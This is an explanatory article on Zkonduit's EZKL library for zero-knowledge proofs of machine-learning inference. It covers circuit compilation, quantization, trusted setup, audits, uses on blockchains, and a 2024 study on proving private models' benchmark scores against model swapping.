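# EZKL and Zkonduit: zero-knowledge proofs that a machine-learning model was run as claimed

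## Zkonduit, its EZKL library and those who have used it

EZKL is a software library for zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML). It lets the operator of a model prove that that specific model produced a given output from a given input. The person checking the proof does not see the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a neural network), and the operator can also hide the input. Zkonduit, the company that makes the library, also trades as EZKL.

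It addresses a problem with how people use large models. They send a question to a company's servers and get an answer back, but nothing in the answer identifies the model that wrote it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) that clients of such a service have no guarantee that the intended model replied, and cannot rerun a large model themselves to check. A provider could advertise one model and serve a cheaper one, a practice known as model swapping. Inference Labs, a company that sells proofs of this kind, describes the same gap in audits. A provider submits a model for certification and later deploys a slightly different one, perhaps compressed or lightly retrained, and regulators have to trust that the model wasn't switched.

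If the provider published the weights, an auditor with enough hardware could repeat a query and compare the answers. A provider whose income depends on its weights will not publish them. Zero-knowledge proofs let an auditor check the computation while the weights stay secret.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Suppose a tenant must show a landlord an income above 40,000 a year but does not want to hand over a tax return. The tenant is the prover, who makes a proof, and the landlord is the verifier, who checks it without redoing the work. When the tenant filed the return, the tax office used a hash function to compute a short string from it, signed the string and gave it to the tenant. This string is called a commitment. Changing any figure in the return would change the string, so the string matches only that return. The string does not reveal the return, because the office included a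 random number in the calculation, which prevents anyone from recovering the figures by trying likely ones.

The tenant now sends the landlord the signed string and a zero-knowledge proof that the income lines in the return it corresponds to add up to more than 40,000. The landlord learns that this is true but nothing else, not even the total. A property called soundness protects the landlord by ensuring that a tenant who earned 30,000 has only a negligible chance of making a proof that passes the check.

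In the earliest zero-knowledge systems, the prover had to answer challenges sent by the verifier, as Inference Labs explains in its glossary. A zk-SNARK (a zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short file that is quick to check and needs no such exchange, so the tenant could send the same file to ten landlords.

The proof doesn't assure the landlord that the tax return was honest. It covers only the arithmetic on the committed figures, so it would still pass if the tenant had invented them and the tax office had signed the string without reading it. A proof of inference, which shows that a given model, run on a given input, produced a given output, has the same limit. A network's weights replace the tax return, and the long series of multiplications and additions that runs the network replaces the sum. The proof doesn't show that the output is correct, fair or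 safe.

Jason Morton, one of Zkonduit's founders, and his colleague Joshia Seam explain zero-knowledge proofs to programmers by comparing them to digital signatures. A signature shows that the holder of a secret key applied one fixed algorithm to a public message. In *ezkl*, their slides for an August talk, Morton and Seam call zero-knowledge proofs "programmable signatures" because the programmer can choose any program and decide which of its inputs stay private.

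### Three statements that EZKL can prove

On the front page of its *EZKL* code repository, Zkonduit lists three statements that a user of the library can prove. They differ in what stays secret, and EZKL's documentation gives a worked example for each.

When the network is public and the data is private, the prover can show that the network produced a given output without revealing the data it was run on. The documentation gives the example of a medical researcher who publishes a model for detecting a disease. The patients' records are confidential, so the researcher proves that the published model achieves the reported benchmark figures on those records, and a reviewer can check this without access to them. The reviewer still has to trust that the records are real.

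With a private network and public data, the prover hides the weights. In the documentation's example, a hedge fund trades on a proprietary model, an investor supplies benchmarking data, and the fund proves that the model performs as well as the fund reported. The prover must also commit to the hidden network, because otherwise the proof only shows that some network produced a given output, such as 0.93, and anybody can build a network that outputs 0.93 for every input. Morton and Seam therefore provide for the secret parts to hash to a value that the prover reveals or that somebody else has signed. A fund that commits to its model only after seeing the investor's data could fit the model to that data.

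When the network and data are both public, the proof's only use is to save the verifier the work of running the model. The documentation gives the example of a portfolio manager who adjusts a client's holdings using a public model and public market prices, and must prove to a program on a blockchain that the model produced the adjustment from those prices.

### Origins

Zkonduit's code repository dates from 5 July 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Morton, then a mathematician at Penn State working on applied algebraic geometry, began to present the project that autumn. EZKL's *Resources* lists a talk at a Stanford blockchain conference on 2 September 2022. On 13 October he gave two short talks at Devcon, the Ethereum developer conference, one introducing zkML and the other on the difficulties it poses for proof systems. Devcon's speaker page, *Jason Morton*,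 gives his affiliation as "ZKonduit & 0xPARC"; 0xPARC is an applied cryptography research group.

The other founder is Alexander Camuto, who goes by dante. EZKL's introduction to the project says the two started it to explore privacy-preserving machine learning and to bring models onto blockchains. *Demystifying ZKML*, a tutorial by an outside developer, credits Camuto and Morton with most of the code's upkeep and says the library's name is pronounced "Ezekiel". By the time of the company's introduction, the team had grown to nine people, and the library could handle simple statistics, small transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) and models based on decision trees.

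Morton had uses beyond blockchains in mind early on. In Fortune (2023), he imagined algorithms that read job applications, issue parking tickets or decide whether someone goes to prison. He was still an associate professor then, but later biographies, including Devcon's, describe him as a former professor and the company's chief executive. According to the slides from the August talk, which probably date from 2023, the system was 10,000 times as fast as it had been the previous September. This is the company's own figure, and it compares the system with a prototype barely two months old. The library's first documented outside review, in March 2025, was Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025), a security audit that took eleven weeks of effort.

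### Why blockchains came first

Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a common record and run small programs, called smart contracts, on it. Every computer that validates the record repeats a contract's calculations, and the user pays for this work in gas, a fee that rises with the number of operations. EZKL's introduction puts the price of a matrix multiplication over 100 dimensions, a routine step in a neural network, at more than five million gas. Morton and Seam put the price of checking an EZKL proof at about 400,000. Doing one such multiplication on Ethereum therefore costs over twelve times as much as checking a proof that may cover an entire network.

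Ethereum also limits a contract to about 24.5 kilobytes, which is too small to hold the weights of a modern network. Even the contract that checks a proof can come close to the limit.

With EZKL, a developer writes the model as an ordinary Python function. The library turns this function into a program that runs the model on normal hardware and returns the result with a proof, and a contract that checks the proof. An application's own contract can then make a payment or change a record based on a calculation done elsewhere.

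Blockchain developers also needed such proofs more than most people did. A bank's customer can complain or sue over a wrong calculation, but a contract that automatically pays strangers needs a mechanical way to check what they submit. The tools already existed, because Ethereum's developers had built zero-knowledge proofs into "rollups", systems that process transactions off the main chain and post a proof of the result to it.

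The company now describes itself more broadly. Its documentation uses the phrase "verifiable AI and analytics", and its entry in a start-up directory, PL Network's *EZKL*, gives its mission as creating robust standards in AI safety. In 2024 its GitHub profile still focused on blockchains, presenting EZKL as the simplest way to run machine learning "for on-chain applications". Almost all the uses that outsiders can trace are in the blockchain market.

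### The library, Lilith and the licence

EZKL's *Products* describes the two parts of the company's business, a library and a hosted service called Lilith. The library is free to install and runs on the user's own computer. But making a proof takes far more memory and processing than running the model, and the company found that ambitious models often overwhelmed developers' laptops and desktops. It therefore built Lilith, which makes EZKL proofs on a cluster of powerful machines. Lilith's commands mirror the library's. The user submits a job, receives a job number, and either asks for the result later or has Lilith send the finished proof to a web address.

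Lilith comes in three tiers. The public cluster is free but limits daily usage and proof storage, and the company intends it for individuals, researchers and small applications. The enterprise cluster doesn't have these limits. A private deployment gives a customer its own Lilith system. Prices for the paid tiers are by arrangement.

A zero-knowledge proof hides private data from the verifier, but the machine that makes the proof has to work with that data, so remote proving means sending the data to that machine. In Zkonduit's example of a Lilith job, the user uploads the model's input as plaintext. A developer with secret weights would therefore have to trust Zkonduit with them or pay for a private deployment on machines the developer controls.

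Statements about EZKL's licence conflict. Inference Labs lists it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use, and Zkonduit called its engine open-source when it applied for funding from Optimism, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. Yet Zkonduit warns on its product page that "past version X.X.X" nobody may use the library commercially without a licence from the company. Zkonduit never replaced the X's with a version number, so it is unclear which release the restriction starts with. If the warning holds, recent versions are better described as source-available than open-source, because anyone may read the code but businesses need permission to use it. Outside contributors license their work to Zkonduit under a separate agreement that lets the company distribute it. A commercial user would have to rely on the licence file of the exact release.

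No funding round is documented. The application, Optimism's *EZKL*, lists $14,000 from the grants platform Gitcoin, and the start-up directory describes the company as seed-stage but gives no investor or amount.

### Who has used it

Zkonduit's best-known application is its own demonstration, Cryptoidol, a singing contest judged by a neural network. EZKL's *Idol Contracts Tutorial* explains the part that runs on the blockchain. A contestant submits a score with a proof to a contract, which passes the proof to a verifier contract along with two public values, the score and the contestant's blockchain address. If the check succeeds, the first contract records the score. Including the address prevents theft by bots that watch blockchains for profitable transactions to copy, because a winning proof resubmitted from another address would fail the check.

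Cryptoidol is a toy that shows the limits of such a proof. The recording is not among the public values, so the proof shows that the judging network gave this score to some input, but not that anybody sang. The contestants also depend on the organisers, because the EZKL team holds the key that lets it replace the judging network at the start of each round.

Ritual, a company that builds AI services for blockchain applications, packaged the library as a ready-made component for operators of its Infernet nodes. According to Ritual's *EZKL proof service*, a node loads a compiled model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, takes an input and returns the output with a proof. The software works, but its documented scope is small. It accepts no requests from a blockchain, and the worked example is a very simple model, a linear regression with ten input values.

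zkVerify, a blockchain whose purpose is to check proofs for other systems, added support for EZKL on 19 November 2025. zkVerify (2025) announced the feature as live on its main network, so developers no longer need to pay for verification on Ethereum. The announcement names no application that uses it.

Giza offered to run the whole process for its customers, from preparing a model to making and checking the proofs, and its documentation called EZKL a pioneering framework. Giza later added a notice at the top of that documentation that all EZKL capabilities are disabled, without giving a date or reason.

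The largest operation linked to EZKL is the proof marketplace that Inference Labs runs on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency for machine-learning work. Inference Labs' *Subnet 2* describes how validators send input data to miners, who run a model on it and return the output with a zero-knowledge proof. The validators check the proof and score the miner on factors such as proof size and response time, and miners with better scores earn higher rewards.

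Inference Labs worked with EZKL early on. It explained its choice of the library on a page of benchmarks, called itself a contributor, and tested EZKL on nanoGPT, a small text-generating network, using a rented machine with 28 processor cores and 448 gigabytes of memory. The company reported in its *Media Room* that the marketplace, then called Omron, had passed 283 million proofs by 20 August 2025, two million more than eight days before, or about 250,000 a day.

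These 283 million proofs should not all be counted as uses of EZKL, because the company did not name the prover that made them. EZKL probably made some of them, given the company's early reliance on it, but nothing published shows how many. The number is also a poor measure of demand, since validators produce the inputs themselves and miners earn rewards for answering. Its attribution is uncertain too, because TAO Daily's *JSTprove Goes Live on DSperse and Introduces Verifiable AI Inference*, a trade report, credits the same 283 million to TruthTensor, a trading platform that had opened only about 40 days earlier.

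Inference Labs has moved to its own tool. *JSTprove* (2025) presents a toolkit built on Expander, a different proof system. The marketplace's code now checks proofs through Expander, and its description does not mention EZKL. Ecosyste.ms shows that the code was last updated on 25 March 2026.

None of these cases is a documented deployment in which a business or regulator relies on EZKL proofs to check a model that matters to it. Independent assessments are consistent with this. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) ranks EZKL as the most mature open-source library of its type but judges it an early beta, not yet suitable for production. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) treats it as important infrastructure for prototypes and "hackathon-style deployments", able to produce proofs within a few seconds for networks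 of the size used to recognise handwritten digits.

### Whether the project is still active

The company showed signs of activity into the summer of 2026. In April, the repository carried a 2026 copyright notice, listed Morton and Camuto as maintainers and still directed users to the remote proving service. A June survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), includes EZKL among the general-purpose compilers for zkML. A speaker biography for a July event, *Jason Morton*, describes him as founder and chief executive of EZKL, although his workshop there was about the future of money. This evidence does not establish that anyone was still fixing the library in late 2026, or that Lilith was still accepting jobs.

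## How EZKL turns a neural network into a proof

A neural network multiplies and adds decimal numbers, while a proof system checks equations between whole numbers. Proving anything about a network therefore requires rewriting it as a circuit, which is a fixed set of equations, called constraints, that all hold only if every step of the computation is correct. Cryptographers traditionally wrote circuits by hand in specialised languages, which is hard for a model with thousands of operations. EZKL is a compiler that writes the circuit automatically.

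A single neuron is enough to show the steps. It takes two inputs, 1.2 and 0.8, multiplies them by the weights 0.5 and −0.25, and adds the products to a bias of 0.1, giving 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. The neuron then applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its output is also 0.5.

### Reducing the model to about 20 operations

The developer first exports the trained model from a library such as PyTorch to ONNX, a standard file format for trained models. The file contains the weights and a graph of operations showing which result feeds into which step.

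ONNX has more than 100 kinds of operation. EZKL's developers began by writing constraints for them one at a time, according to Camuto, Gănescu and colleagues in *Honey I SNARKED the GPT* (2023). They then discovered tract, a library from the Sonos team that rewrites an ONNX graph using a much smaller set of operations, so EZKL needs constraints for only about 20.

So few are enough because many ONNX operations are combinations or special cases of others. For example, averaging a list is a sum followed by multiplication by a constant. The largest saving comes from Einstein summation, a notation that describes many linear operations by labelling rows and columns with letters. The product of two matrices A and B is written "ik,kj→ij". The letters before the arrow label the rows and columns of A and B, and the letters after it label those of the result. Because k does not appear after the arrow,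 the operation sums over k. If the first row of A is (1, 2) and the first column of B is (3, 4), the top-left entry of the result is 1·3 + 2·4 = 11.

Other letters give other operations. "ij→ji" swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and "ij→j" adds up each column. "i,i→" multiplies two lists item by item and adds the results. This is called a dot product, and the neuron computes one from its weights and inputs.

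EZKL can check any of these operations by repeating its dot-product constraint over the right rows and columns. Camuto and colleagues report that implementing this let the library handle the attention layers of transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) lists four patterns from which EZKL builds every operation: a running dot product, a running sum or product, item-by-item arithmetic, and a lookup in a table of permitted values. A harder case in the paper is the maximum of a list. To prove that 7 is the largest of 3, 7 and 5, the prover subtracts 6 (one less than the claimed maximum) from each number and applies ReLU, which gives 0, 1 and 0. The constraints require every result to be 0 or 1, so no number can exceed 7, and at least one result to be 1, so 7 must be in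 the list. A false claim of 5 would fail because it produces a 3, and a false claim of 8 would fail because it produces only zeros.

### From decimals to integers

EZKL builds its circuits for Halo2, a proof system first developed for the cryptocurrency Zcash. Halo2 works with whole numbers, which wrap round to zero when they reach a very large prime. EZKL therefore multiplies each decimal by a fixed scale factor and rounds the result to a whole number, a step called quantization.

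At a scale of 128, the weights 0.5 and −0.25 become 64 and −32. The inputs become 153.6 and 102.4, which round to 154 and 102. A weight times an input has a scale of 128², or 16,384, so the bias of 0.1 is multiplied by 16,384 and rounded to 1638. The neuron's sum is then 64·154 − 32·102 + 1638 = 8230. Dividing by 128 restores the original scale and gives 64 with a remainder of 38. Since 64/128 is 0.5, the result matches the exact answer.

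Arithmetic modulo a prime has no negative numbers, so the circuit stores −32 as the prime minus 32. If the prime were 101, −32 would be stored as 69, because 69 + 32 = 101, which equals zero modulo 101. The software reads numbers near the top of the range as negative.

The neuron's answer was exact partly by luck, because the last rounding removed the earlier error. The rounded inputs stand for about 1.203 and 0.797, and the sum stood for 0.5023 before the division. If the first input were 1.21, the true answer would be 0.505, but the circuit can only output multiples of 1/128. It would give 0.5 if it rounded down and about 0.508 if it rounded to the nearest integer.

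In a deep network, these errors carry over from layer to layer. South and colleagues found that outputs could differ from the original model's by a few percent when they gave up accuracy to save resources. If two labels are almost tied, rounding can change which one scores higher. The proof covers only the integer version of the model, so a proved benchmark score is the score of that version. The developer can measure the loss of accuracy before generating any proofs, because running the integer model takes little compute.

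An optional calibration step helps to choose the scale. In EZKL's *Setup*, the developer can optimise the settings for accuracy or for resource use. A larger scale reduces rounding errors but makes the numbers bigger. Numbers also grow with depth, because each multiplication adds another factor of 128 to the scale. EZKL therefore has to divide them back down periodically, as it did with 8230.

### The neuron in Halo2's table

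Halo2 lays out a computation as a table and applies constraints to cells in the same row or in nearby rows. A simplified layout for the neuron is:

| Step | Values used | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 64, 154 | 9856 | 64·154 + 0 = 9856 |
| Second product | −32, 102 | 6592 | −32·102 + 9856 = 6592 |
| Bias | 6592, 1638 | 8230 | 6592 + 1638 = 8230 |
| Rescaling | 8230 | 64, remainder 38 | 128·64 + 38 = 8230, and the remainder is from 0 to 127 |
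| ReLU | 64 | 64 | the pair (64, 64) is in the ReLU table |

The circuit cannot divide and round directly, so the prover supplies the quotient and the remainder. A constraint then checks that the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, equals the original number. A quotient of 100 and a remainder of −4570 would also satisfy this equation, so a range check limits the remainder, which leaves 64 as the only possible quotient.

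For ReLU, the circuit includes a prepared table of pairs such as (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The prover shows that the ReLU's input and output form one of these pairs. If the rescaled sum had been −64, the only acceptable output would have been 0.

The tutorial *Demystifying ZKML* uses a neuron with one input to explain the four types of column in Halo2's table. Advice columns hold private inputs and intermediate results, and instance columns hold public values. Fixed columns contain constants and lookup tables, and selector columns switch constraints on for particular rows. The neuron needed three advice columns and one instance column.

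Copy constraints force two cells to hold the same value. One of them ties the 8230 in the bias row to the 8230 in the rescaling row. Without it, a prover could compute the sum correctly and then rescale a different number.

The number of rows must be a power of two, but there can be any number of columns. When a long calculation fills a column, EZKL continues it in new ones and carries the running total across with a copy constraint. Large models can therefore fit in a limited number of rows, though *Trust the Process* (Ganescu and Passerat-Palmbach, 2024) notes that the extra columns increase proving time.

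EZKL puts the whole model in one continuous block, which Camuto and colleagues say leaks very little about its architecture. But South and colleagues warn that an outsider can still tell what type of model it is, such as a convolutional network or a transformer.

### Why non-linear functions are expensive

Constraints consist of additions and multiplications, which suit a dot product but not ReLU. Computing ReLU requires comparing a number with zero, and no simple equation modulo a prime can test whether a number is negative. Approximating functions such as e^x, which transformers use in attention layers, would take a long chain of multiplications.

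A lookup table replaces that work with a check that a pair of values is in a list. The proof system checks both values at once by merging them into a single number with a random multiplier. EZKL replaced Halo2's original lookup method with a more efficient one called logUp.

But a direct table needs a row for every possible input. At a scale of 128, covering the numbers from −8 to 8 takes 2,049 rows, and at a scale of 16,384 it takes more than 262,000. If a value falls outside the table, even an honest prover cannot make a proof. EZKL therefore lets developers add a safety margin to the range found in calibration, and warns that a larger margin is safer but slower.

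In *Jolt Atlas*, Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026) object that EZKL can build such tables only for small ranges of values. They are promoting a competing prover, but a direct table for 32-bit numbers would indeed have more than four billion rows. *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning* makes the same criticism of direct tables in general and proposes splitting numbers into digits, so that a small table can check each digit.

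Newer versions of EZKL appear to use this approach for at least some operations. In 2023, the library used direct tables both for ReLU and for dividing numbers back down. Later settings allowed a range check for the division. The documented settings for newer versions include a base for splitting numbers and a number of "legs", or digits.

With base 128 and two digits, −300 becomes a minus sign and the digits 2 and 44, because 2·128 + 44 = 300. The circuit checks each digit against a table of 128 entries, then sets ReLU's output to zero because the sign is minus. The prover cannot claim the wrong sign, because no two digits with a plus sign make −300. Two digits and a sign cover every number from −16,383 to 16,383, for which a direct table would need 32,767 rows. The objection from Benno and colleagues is therefore weaker for ReLU in newer versions. It probably still applies to e^x, which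 depends on the number's full value and not just its sign.

The newer settings also include Freivalds' argument, which checks matrix products with less computation. To check that A times B equals C, the circuit multiplies both sides by a list of random numbers and compares the results. For 100 by 100 matrices, this takes about 30,000 multiplications instead of a million, and a wrong C has a negligible chance of passing.

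### From the table to a short proof

The verifier never sees the filled-in table. Halo2 turns each column into a polynomial, a formula whose values at a fixed set of points are the column's entries. The constraints become equations between polynomials. The prover commits to the polynomials, then shows the equations hold at a random point.

One random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, and Halo2 picks from a far larger set, so a false equation will almost certainly fail. The prover gets the point by hashing its own commitments, so it cannot choose a convenient one and need not wait for the verifier to send one.

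### The trusted setup

EZKL normally uses a type of commitment called KZG, after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, who published it in 2010. A KZG commitment is a disguised form of a polynomial's value at a secret number s. Provers can calculate it without knowing s because they have a structured reference string (SRS), a public file containing s, s², s³ and so on in the same disguise. They can multiply the entries by known numbers and add them, but cannot work out s.

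The security of the proofs depends on s staying secret. Suppose a prover has committed to a polynomial f and claims that its value at a point u is v. If the claim is true, there is a polynomial q for which f(X) − v = (X − u)·q(X). The verifier checks this equation only at X = s, as zkSecurity's *Variants of KZG* explains. If v is wrong, no such polynomial exists, and a prover who does not know s has a negligible chance of passing. But a prover who knows s can calculate the number (f(s) − v)/(s − u), which passes the check for any v. They could then forge a proof that a model produced any output, and no one could detect the forgery from the proof. South and colleagues call the leftover secret "toxic waste" and warn that it would remove the proof's privacy as well as its security.

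EZKL relies on a public ceremony, the Perpetual Powers of Tau, to create the string. Contributors take turns multiplying the secret by a random number of their own, which they are supposed to delete afterwards. If three people contribute a, b and c, the final secret is a·b·c. If the second person has deleted b, the other two cannot work out the secret, even together. The secret therefore stays unknown as long as at least one contributor is honest, even if all the others collude.

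The same string works for different models, and most users download it. EZKL has a command for making a new one, but it is intended only for testing because whoever makes the string could keep the secret used to generate it, so an auditor should confirm that a developer used the public string. EZKL's settings also offer a different type of commitment, the inner product argument, which Halo2 originally used and which needs no secret setup.

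### Keys, witness, proof and check

The developer next runs a command, also called setup, that combines the circuit with the public string. It produces a proving key for making proofs and a verification key for checking them. Both are specific to the circuit, so changing a layer or the scale requires new keys.

Before making the keys, the developer also has to decide which values are private. Weights marked as fixed become part of the circuit, and anyone with the proving key can extract them. Secret weights have to go in private columns instead, and the developer can have the circuit compute a hash of them as a commitment.

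To make a proof, the prover runs the integer model on an input and records the witness, which EZKL's *Prove* defines as the input, every intermediate result, the output and any other data the proof needs. For the neuron, the witness consists of the values in the table above. The prover doesn't share the witness because it contains the secrets. A mock run can test whether the witness satisfies the constraints before the prover starts the computationally intensive proof.

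The verifier needs the proof, the verification key, the settings and the public string, but not the witness or the proving key. EZKL's *Getting Started* describes how to check the proof from the command line, in Python or on Ethereum. For Ethereum, the developer deploys the verifier contract and can put the verification key in a separate contract.

The verifier checks the proof only against the circuit encoded in the verification key. A dishonest developer could publish a key for a different circuit, so the verifier also needs evidence that the key belongs to the advertised model.

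### Missing constraints and the security audit

The cryptography guarantees that the constraints hold, but not that the compiler generated every constraint needed. Suppose EZKL left out the range check on the neuron's remainder. A prover could then use the quotient 100 and the remainder −4570 to prove an output of about 0.78 instead of 0.5, even with genuine weights and inputs. Honest users might never notice the omission, because their own proofs would still pass.

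Flaws of this type, called underconstrained circuits, have appeared in other zero-knowledge systems. One in zkSync, a system that processes Ethereum transactions, could have let a dishonest prover take funds worth $1.9 billion, according to *zkFuzz* (2025). In *Lessons from the auditing trenches*, the security firm Veridise reviewed its last 100 audits and found that missing constraints were more likely than any other type of bug to be high or critical severity. Trail of Bits, which audited EZKL, describes finding several such flaws in Axiom, another system built on Halo2, in *A deep dive into Axiom’s Halo2 circuits* (2025).

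EZKL's *Security* argues that compiled circuits should eventually be less prone to such errors than handwritten ones. This is plausible, because developers can test and fix one pattern for ReLU more thoroughly than hundreds of separate circuits. But an error in that pattern would affect every model that uses it.

The same page still says that EZKL "has not been audited", but Trail of Bits audited it in March 2025. Zkonduit says the audit covered version 21.0.0 and links to the full report. Neither Zkonduit's notice nor the auditor's catalogue entry gives the number of flaws, their severity or what Zkonduit fixed, so the audit's existence alone is not evidence that the circuits are sound. The audit also does not cover code that Zkonduit has changed since that version.

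## Proving a private model's test results: the 2024 experiment

A proof of inference covers one answer, but developers usually advertise a model by its score on a whole test. In 2024, South and colleagues used EZKL to prove test results for models whose weights stayed secret. The team came from MIT, Microsoft Research, the University of Adelaide and EZKL, and included both of the company's founders, so this was not an independent trial of the library. They presented the work at a workshop on algorithmic fairness at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

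Earlier zkML papers had mentioned proofs of accuracy as a possible use without working out the details. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* now treats them as a separate branch of the field, "verifiable testing", alongside proofs of training and inference.

### False scores and swapped models

A provider can lie about a secret model's score because nobody can rerun the test without the weights. It might announce that the model gets 100% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, when no such model exists.

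A vendor can also swap models after the test. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. In their example, a vendor retrains a model to be safer and less biased, which makes it perform worse at other tasks. The vendor publishes the retrained model's safety results, then serves the original model. To make the swap, the vendor only has to redirect customers' requests to a different model on its servers.

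### From committed weights to a proved score

The provider commits to its weights with a hash, runs the model as usual on the test questions, and makes a proof for each answer. The proofs show the hash, the questions and the answers. South and colleagues call this package a verifiable evaluation attestation.

For a test of 1,000 handwritten digits, the verifier checks 1,000 proofs, confirms that they all contain the same hash, and compares the answers with the correct labels. If 970 match, the score is 97%. The verifier also has to confirm that the package covers all 1,000 digits, because a provider could otherwise leave out the 30 wrong answers and claim 100%.

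If a customer later doubts an answer from the live service, the provider can prove that a model with the same hash produces it. The provider cannot prove this if it has swapped the model and the committed weights would give a different answer.

A plain bundle of proofs reveals the model's answer to every test item, which a competitor could use to train a copycat model. But the answers also let outsiders look for problems the provider did not report. For example, a face-recognition model can have high overall accuracy and still do much worse on women or people with darker skin.

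The provider can hide the answers by making another proof that checks all the others and reveals only the final score. This requires a custom circuit, and somebody has to check that it calculates the score correctly. For digits, the circuit only has to compare labels, but for a coding test it would have to confirm that the model generated each token (a word or piece of a word) in the right order, then run the finished program and check its output.

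Both methods still reveal the type of network. South and colleagues say future versions could hide some details, such as the number of layers, but the proofs would be larger. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a later system for proving language models' results on public text, avoids the issue by making the architecture part of the public claim.

### What the proofs cost

The team measured eight models on servers without graphics processors. The original machine had 10 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. Five of the results show how costs grew:

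| Model | Parameters | Constraints | Time to prove | Time to check | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small perceptron | 3,600 | 1,920 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 35,840 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM | 29,000 | 495,700 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image decoder | 1,065,000 | 2,016,600 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 9,398,900 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

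The perceptron is a basic network that recognizes handwritten digits, and the image decoder turns a short list of numbers into a picture of a face. The decoder had four times as many parameters as nanoGPT, yet its proof took a twentieth of the time. Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters, because each operation adds constraints and some networks use the same parameter many times.

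A perceptron uses each weight once per run. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so a filter with nine weights applied at 676 positions needs 6,084 multiplications. A transformer such as nanoGPT applies its weights to every token in the text. The perceptron performed about one operation per parameter, the decoder about 12, and nanoGPT about 200.

South and colleagues describe proving time as roughly proportional to the number of constraints, rounded up to a power of two. But their nanoGPT proof took almost 20 times as long as the decoder's, although its circuit was only eight times as large after rounding.

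Memory limited the size of the models. The prover has to hold the proving key in memory, and nanoGPT's key took up 219 gigabytes, far more memory than a normal desktop computer has. The verifier needed only a verification key of about 4 kilobytes and a proof of 0.7 megabytes, and checking the proof took less than three seconds.

Language models are especially slow to test because each generated token needs its own proof. The team ran nanoGPT on a sample of HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. If each solution takes 200 tokens, the full test needs 32,800 proofs. At 2,781 seconds per proof, one machine would need about 2.9 years.

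The provider could make the proofs in parallel, because it already knows all the tokens from the ordinary run. A thousand machines could finish in just over a day. But nanoGPT is tiny, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still describes zero-knowledge proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

South and colleagues suggest proving a large network in separate blocks. They expect this to reduce the total computation because, they say, computation grows more slowly than model size. But if doubling a model's size less than doubles the computation, two half-sized proofs take more computation than one full-sized proof. Splitting would still reduce peak memory use, and it could save time if proving time rises as steeply with model size as it did for nanoGPT.

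### Answering first and proving later

Customers would not wait 46 minutes for a token, so South and colleagues propose a strategy they call "predict, then prove". The provider returns the answer immediately and saves the witness, which takes almost no extra work. It can then make the proof minutes or months later. This suits uses where somebody may need to review a decision afterwards, such as a medical model that a regulator has approved. It offers less protection when the customer has to act on the answer at once.

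The provider can save even more by making proofs only when someone challenges an answer. Customers can challenge suspicious answers, or an auditor can challenge answers at random. Suppose 5% of answers come from a swapped model and each of those would fail its proof. The chance that 60 random challenges miss them all is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The number of challenges needed depends on the share of answers that are swapped, and hardly at all on how many answers the provider gives. If only 1% were swapped, the auditor would need about 300 challenges for the same chance.

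These figures are optimistic, because a cheaper model will often give the same answer as the committed one, particularly to a yes-or-no question. If half of the cheaper model's answers match, the auditor needs about 120 challenges instead of 60.

The provider must not know in advance which answers the auditor will challenge. *NanoZK* (2026) applies the same rule when the auditor checks only some layers of a language model. The prover has to commit to the values passed between all the layers before the layers to be checked are randomly selected, because otherwise it could cheat in the unchecked ones.

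### Who pays for the challenges

A challenge costs far more than the original answer. South and colleagues suggest that the provider could pay where the law requires audits. Elsewhere, the customer could pay a fee and receive a reward if the provider fails. For random audits that each cost *c* and happen with probability *p*, they propose a reward of *c*/*p*, which they say would cover the customer's expected costs.

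It would do so only if *p* were the probability that a challenge exposes a swap. Suppose a challenge costs $10 and a customer challenges one answer in ten. The formula gives a reward of $100. If 5% of answers are swapped and would fail, the customer wins an average of $5 per challenge, which is $5 less than the challenge costs. Dividing the cost by 5% instead gives a reward of $200, and the customer breaks even.

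But the customer doesn't know the rate of swapping in advance. A $200 reward would bring in only $2 per challenge on average if the rate were 1%, and nothing if the provider were honest. So rewards alone can't pay for routine checks on providers that rarely or never cheat. A regulator, the provider or its customers would have to cover the difference.

### Whether the model really gave the answer

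A later proof shows that the committed model can produce an answer, but not that it produced the one the customer received. Suppose the provider uses a cheaper model to answer a customer's request, and it outputs "yes". If the committed model also outputs "yes", the provider can prove that result when the customer challenges the answer. South and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but argue that enough proofs on varied inputs would show that the served model has the same properties as the committed one, which they consider a reasonable guarantee in practice. This is plausible for everyday behaviour, but random challenges could easily miss a model that differs only on rare requests.

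Chatbots widen the gap because they usually choose words with some randomness. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software draws a token using those probabilities. With the right draws, the committed model could produce almost any text. A provider that could pick the random numbers after a challenge might therefore be able to justify a swapped answer, so it should commit to those numbers beforehand.

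Rounding creates the opposite risk, that an honest provider serving the original model can fail a challenge because the integer version chooses a different token. South and colleagues would accept answers that match within set accuracy bounds, but loose bounds could also let a slightly cheaper model pass.

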